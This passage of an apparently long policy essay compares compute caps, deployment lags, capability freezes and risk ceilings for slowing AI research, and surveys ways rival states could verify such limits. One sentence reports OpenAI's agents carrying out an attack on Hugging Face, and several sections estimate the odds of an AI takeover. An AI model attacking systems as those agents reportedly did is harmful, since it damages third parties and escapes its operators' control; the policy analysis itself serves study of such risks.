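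Auditors also need money, skill and independence. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California lawmakers have passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028. It also reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI output. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, paid for it with credits. An auditor that can't afford to run the models it is examining depends on the company's goodwill, even if the company never tries to influence the findings. A government could remove this dependence by paying for the audits itself, perhaps from a fee on AI companies.

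Two weeks between disclosures is short by the standards of financial auditing. If auditors need months to check each report, a company could break a cap and gain from it before anyone objected. Auditors inside the company could watch the logs as they come in, which is one reason to prefer them to auditors who visit once a year.

### Checks between rival states

The United States can't fine a Chinese laboratory or protect its whistleblowers, and China has the same problem with American companies. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its researchers' code. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is therefore more optimistic about regulation within a country than about restraint between countries. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, by the blogger josefely (2026), argues that a slowdown by only one side doesn't work and surveys methods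 that each could use to check on the other.

An agreement between them would probably start with a register of AI chips. The few companies that make advanced chips could report new ones, but the governments would also have to find those already sold. Many of these are used outside the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. If the register missed 1% of the world's AI chips, the missing chips would equal 7% to 10% of those OpenAI was using.

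The register would also have to record who is using each chip, not just who owns it, because some leading developers mainly rent their chips from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Each entry would need updating when a lease changes hands.

Inspectors want evidence about the work done on declared chips without seeing the secrets in it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways to get this evidence. These methods included confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Participants also discussed sensors that measure a chip's physical behaviour from outside.

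One such sensor measures the electric current into a chip, which varies with the chip's work. Inspectors record the current during permitted work and then look for departures from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an experiment from November in which the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short measurement periods when the chip was doing prohibited training. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

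One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would probably need to ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once. A more serious weakness is that the monitor can fail silently if the original recording is corrupt, so both sides would have to trust how the inspectors made it.

In output recomputation, inspectors rerun some of a data center's work on chips they trust and compare the results. The check is useful because the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning can look like serving customers. A country could run them in a data center that is allowed only to serve customers, then secretly send the results elsewhere for training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a version of recomputation that would leave less than 0.01% of a communication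 channel's capacity for hidden data. The paper predicts that this measure, or any one of several others, would make training infeasible with current algorithms.

All these methods are better at detecting training than at showing why someone is running a model. A current sensor might distinguish training from customer service, but it can't show whether a model is helping a doctor or designing its own successor. Inspectors would have to read the model's work to learn that, and a rival state would resist. Training caps and bans are therefore better suited to an international agreement than deployment lags are. Research compute caps fall in between, because inspectors could verify that a minimum share of compute goes to customers more easily than they could classify the experiments.

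Undeclared chips are a problem under any agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development, has proposed an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. About 100 A100 chips could complete a run that size in a year at full speed, so inspectors couldn't rely on looking for enormous data centers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a secret run spread over many small sites. The United States and China could each demand inspections of random or suspected sites, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others. MIRI concludes that several methods together make it "highly unlikely" that the run would stay secret. Nobody has tested that conclusion against a government trying to hide such a run.

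The tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert who used AI agents heavily, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centers down. Inspectors and satellites would check that they stayed off. Better verification would let countries turn the data centers back on for permitted uses, which would make the treaty much less expensive.

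*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that its measures might take around a year to put in place, and that developers would then need at least another year to find algorithms that get around them. That second year would give governments time to build stronger security into the chips. But the estimate assumes that AI isn't rapidly speeding up research. If governments wait until it is before they act, AI researchers might find a way around the measures before the stronger security is ready.

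## How each limit changes the pace of progress, alone and combined

A compute cap slows AI research as soon as it takes effect, while a deployment lag does little until new models start to speed up research. The choice between them therefore depends partly on when a government most needs the extra time.

### Early and late effects

Suppose AI does all the research, and the pace of research is proportional to the AI's capability. A cap that halves the pace of research then doubles the time capability takes to double. The table compares capability's doubling time, in months, under such a cap and under a nine-month lag.

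| Neither limit | Cap alone | Lag alone | Both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 48 | 29.6 | 53.9 |
| 6 | 12 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

If capability would otherwise double every two years, the cap slows progress much more than the lag does. The lag becomes the stronger limit once capability would otherwise double in less than 4.5 months.

With a stricter cap, that point comes later. The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable, and a 15% cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.4. If AI does all the research, progress slows by the same factor. A nine-month lag would slow progress as much only if capability were otherwise doubling about once a month. The cap has a smaller effect while people still do much of the research, because it doesn't reduce the number of human researchers. Under the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic, the cap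 would roughly halve the pace of software progress.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model shows the same pattern. A nine-month lag allows faster progress than the project's minimum compute shares for customers and safety research do when capability is low, and slower progress when it is high.

The project considers time gained later, when AI is more capable, more valuable because going too fast is riskier then and people would have smarter AI systems to help with safety research and government. A cap at a constant percentage gains most of its time at fairly low levels of capability, which the project counts as a drawback.

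However, an early slowdown is more certain to happen. A government that plans to wait until AI is dangerously capable might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has reached the first. Early limits also give companies and auditors practice.

On 24 November 2026, elifland and romeo compared compute caps with limits on AI research ability and judged the caps "similarly good or slightly better". In their view, caps have the advantage of slowing progress immediately, while a lag or freeze has long-term and structural benefits. These may include those the AI Futures Project sees in a lag, such as the public getting each model before the company's researchers do.

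The post calls a change of mind about this verdict "very possible" and says the two options are close enough that campaigners should support whichever is much more feasible. One of its two writers, Romeo Dean, had published the plan for a 15% cap with Thomas Larsen a week earlier.

Elifland and romeo were responding to Evan Hubinger, who prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute. The two sides disagree partly because they are comparing different rules. Hubinger's block would mostly depend on a risk assessment, so it could last two weeks for one model and two years for another. The lags and caps that elifland and romeo compare are fixed in size and don't depend on a risk assessment. Hubinger doesn't seem to oppose every rule about compute, since the AI Futures Project credits Hubinger with inspiring its minimum share of compute for safety research.

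### Estimates of the delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

A simple calculation gives a delay of similar length. The cap is a share of a company's compute, so the permitted amount grows as the company buys chips. If its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's AI computing capacity, it regains its original amount of research compute after:

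ln (66 / 15) / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.24 years

Under the cap, the company's research compute grows at the same rate as it would without one, but is always about 15 months behind.

In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute for experiments and training. If compute growth halves, a task length that doubled every seven months doubles every fourteen. A share cap causes a one-time drop in research compute, after which growth continues at the old rate. A cap at a fixed amount stops the growth, so its effect increases over time. But the model assumes that software improvements can't set off an intelligence explosion without more compute. If they can, a fixed cap would slow progress less than it does in the model.

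One of Westover's options would limit AI research to a tenth of what companies spent on compute at the end of 2026. If this meant a fixed amount of compute and a company's total compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, research would use less than 1% of the total after two years. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, research could still use 15%.

All these delays are model estimates, because no company has yet worked under such a cap. In the AI Futures Project's August projections, the limits start when companies reach a milestone called Automated Coder, at which they would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The project combines its minimum compute shares with the median assumptions of two of its forecasters about how fast AI would progress without limits.

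The results therefore depend on when AI automates coding, how quickly it improves after that, and how much safety research also helps capabilities. The staff's median dates for the Automated Coder milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Limits that started before the milestone would mostly delay it and add less time afterwards. The staff agree that strong limits would be worthwhile around that milestone. Some think they would clearly be good today, while others expect little or no benefit from starting so soon.

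Lifland estimates that a lag of 60 to 90 days would delay progress by two to five months, depending on the milestone, which is much less than a year. But that lag is short, while the 15% cap is a deep cut in research compute, so the estimates don't show how the cap would compare with a nine-month lag.

### When a limit ends

Some of the time a limit gains could be lost when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been without the limit. If developers only return to their old rate of progress, the delay is permanent.

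Catching up is fairly easy once a training cap is lifted. If the largest training runs had been growing 5-fold a year before a two-year cap, a company with enough chips could then attempt a run 25 times as large, using all the methods it had discovered in the meantime. The run might take only a few months.

Under a research compute cap, a company's spare chips mostly serve customers. When a 15% cap ends, the company can move those chips back to research and increase its research compute 4.4-fold. The increase could be far larger after a cap set at a fixed amount of compute. If a company's research were held to a tenth of the compute it had at the end of 2026 while its total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, it could increase its research compute about seventyfold when the cap ended two years later. The AI Futures Project calls such unused potential "dry tinder" and worries that it could cause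 a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. To address this risk, the project has proposed what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

A company leaving a research compute cap would have fewer unused discoveries than one leaving a training cap, because it would have run fewer experiments. It would have to do the missing research before it could catch up. More chips would speed up that research, but some experiments would still have to wait for the results of others. Some of the company's chips might also be committed to customers, and it might have bought fewer chips during the cap if research had been one of the main reasons to buy them.

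A capability freeze leaves a different kind of overhang, a better AI researcher that the company has but isn't allowed to use. Suppose capability would double every six months if AI did all the research without limits. After a two-year freeze, the company's best model is 3.8 times as capable as the one it may use for research, so the pace of research rises 3.8-fold when the freeze ends. Under a nine-month lag, the best model is only 1.8 times as capable as the permitted one, so ending the lag causes a smaller jump. That jump doesn't grow if the nine-month rule stays in force for longer.

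In this calculation, capability doubles every six months again after the freeze, but stays about a year behind where it would have been. A real company might recover part of that year by using ideas its researchers had saved up, or chips it had bought during the freeze.

felipecalerof argues that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period may leave people with no more time during that period, and possibly less. Nobody knows when the period will begin, and an early pause also prevents people from learning more about when it will. Felipecalerof therefore prefers a cap that rises over time at a rate the government can change. Companies would get the extra compute gradually, so there would be less to release all at once.

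### Rivals outside the limit

Rivals can keep working while one company or country slows down. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could still pause on its own if it made the pause conditional. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move staff to alignment research and products. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, it would resume training.

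Irving's plan limits how much a company can lose by going first. The company could also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition as others joined. But someone would have to decide whether the others were really following. Irving acknowledges a similar problem with conditional agreements between companies, which require them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors are doing.

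If only the United States paused, China could catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if American development stopped completely. It would take longer under a 15% cap, because American companies would continue to make progress. The project thinks limits in the United States alone could gain at most about a year, unless China chose to regulate as well. An international agreement could gain years or even decades.

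American limits would also slow Chinese developers, because some American discoveries reach them through publications, theft and distillation. If American companies discovered fewer methods and trained weaker models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. A compute cap slows the discovery of new methods immediately. With an internal deployment lag, however, American companies may still sell their newest models, and Chinese companies can learn from the outputs while American researchers wait to use the models.

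The project's minimum share for safety research could spread some discoveries to competitors in China, who could read the published results. This is one reason the project would require only safety research to be public in a domestic scheme, though it has recommended publishing all AI research under an international agreement. If Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway, the United States loses less by publishing them.

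*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, published by Forethought) gives more weight to the US advantage in chips than to American models' lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. That might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast if both companies' AI were equally capable. American companies could therefore lose some of their lead in models while improving safety and security, and still keep up with Chinese research using only part of their compute.

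How much of this advantage would remain depends on the cap. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and Chinese companies use 66% of theirs for research:

| American limit on research | American research compute | Chinese research compute |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 1.35 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.66 |

A 15% cap would leave American companies with twice as much research compute as Chinese companies, but a 5% cap would leave them with about a third less. Even under the 15% cap, a single American company with 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's total compute would have a fifth less research compute than that counterpart. Competing American companies don't normally pool their chips or share their best methods, so their combined total may overstate how fast any one of them could progress.

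A lag wouldn't reduce American compute. American companies could run many more copies of an older model than Chinese companies could run of a newer one, and do more experiments with them. Whether that would make up for the older model depends on how well quantity can replace quality in AI research.

Compute is also useful outside research. If China used half its compute for AI research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. Parrack thinks the United States could then run far more AI workers in the economy, and enough AI defenders to outnumber China's attackers.

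Parrack also suggests that a slower pace might delay the United States little or not at all, because rushing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. This is a good argument for a mild slowdown. But a limit designed to delay progress by a year would have to prevent much longer setbacks to make up for the lost time, and most of the lost time Parrack describes was at one company.

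Theft could remove the American lead at any pace of progress. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or copy secret methods overnight, and says American companies aren't on course to protect themselves against a foreign government. The AI Futures Project uses the risk of theft to argue for slowing down. If American companies race to superhuman AI with poor security, China might have it soon afterwards. They could end up with a larger lead when it matters most by developing capabilities more slowly and improving security quickly.

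### Using both limits

Some proposals limit both compute and the use of AI in research. Westover suggests that the United States quickly adopt a lag, a freeze, a limit on research compute, or some combination. Companies would use the time to protect themselves against foreign governments and work on safety, while governments tried to negotiate an international ban. If the governments could not agree, Westover would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain more time, which shows how much the plan depends on an agreement.

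The international ban Westover has in mind is MIRI's draft, which would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research that advances toward superintelligence. The research ban covers work by people as well as AI, so it goes further than a deployment lag or a ban on using AI systems as researchers.

The agreement's limit on training runs and its ban on research support each other. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, is a hundred times MIRI's limit. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model within the limit after about 4.2 years. If the research ban reduced the yearly gain to 1.2-fold, a hypothetical figure, matching it would take about 25 years. The limit on training runs also makes the research ban less fragile, because someone who secretly discovers a better method still can't legally use it in a large run.

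This combination is much more severe than the one elifland and romeo support. Their version would let companies keep developing more capable AI, but with less compute and with older AI systems doing the research. MIRI's version would hold capability down, and Westover would keep the ban until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely. MIRI's version would also need far more countries to agree. If it failed after ten years, its members might still have many chips that they had used for other purposes, and any member could start a large training run.

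A middle course would start with a compute cap, which slows research immediately, and then add a lag before the point when AI does most of the research. In the simple model above, adding a nine-month lag to a cap that halves the pace lengthens the doubling time from 48 to 53.9 months if progress is slow, but from 2 to 5.8 months if it is fast. The lag would slow progress only slightly while people still did most of the research, and it would already be in place if AI suddenly became much better at research.

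### Limiting risk instead

Both kinds of limit control the speed of progress, which is only loosely related to danger. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would limit the danger itself. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk that each company's work causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). The government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

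In the project's example, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The United States could reduce that chance to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Assuming three leading companies, the project converts the 40% into a limit on takeover risk of roughly 1% a month for each company.

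The rounding matters because three companies that each ran a risk of exactly 1% a month would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the period from 18 to 30 months, each company's ceiling would have to be about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. Even that would be an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. The project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

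A risk ceiling would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even if those methods used ten times as much compute. It would also allow faster progress whenever a company could show that doing so was safe. A compute cap doesn't reward safer methods and may push companies toward whichever methods use the least compute. But a risk ceiling could leave dangers that take longer to appear unaddressed, because a company might keep its risk low this month without doing the research needed to control much more capable AI later.

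Westover's objections to safety findings apply here too, especially the objection that nobody yet knows how to assess these risks reliably. Westover adds that companies might avoid releasing models or testing them on dangerous tasks, because a bad result could force them to stop. The public would then know less about what AI can do. Other companies and countries also have little reason to believe a promise to stop once things become dangerous, whereas a company that slows down now makes a sacrifice they can see.

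These objections are more about when to introduce a risk ceiling than whether to have one. Westover wants fixed limits now and a better science of risk assessment later. The AI Futures Project lists a risk ceiling last among its four options because it takes the most preparation.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, would make any slowdown conditional. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new applications, or making AI and society safer.

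People who disagree about recursive improvement might all accept such a rule, because those who doubt that AI will speed up research much can agree to a threshold they never expect a company to reach. IFP says that a "paced" form of automated research could still be much faster than today's, and it doesn't aim to hold AI to its present pace. It warns that without preparation, a frightened public might demand cruder measures, such as a ban on data centers, which would also stop people from using existing AI.

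The plan can't slow progress until someone sets its thresholds, which don't exist yet. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to develop guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and would give it at least $84 million a year. The plan also has the weakness that Westover compares to braking near a cliff. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities kept growing exponentially.

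How a company uses the freed compute may matter as much as the delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from capabilities to safety gives researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but the world also spends longer at each dangerous level. If the compute comes from customers instead, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before.

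In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, and on limits to how much service customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed. They don't rule out larger benefits from a much longer slowdown. But they raise a problem for plans that move most of the freed compute to customers, such as Larsen and Dean's example, which moves about 70% of it. If Gan is right, a company could reduce the danger considerably by moving compute from customers to safety research, without slowing AI progress.
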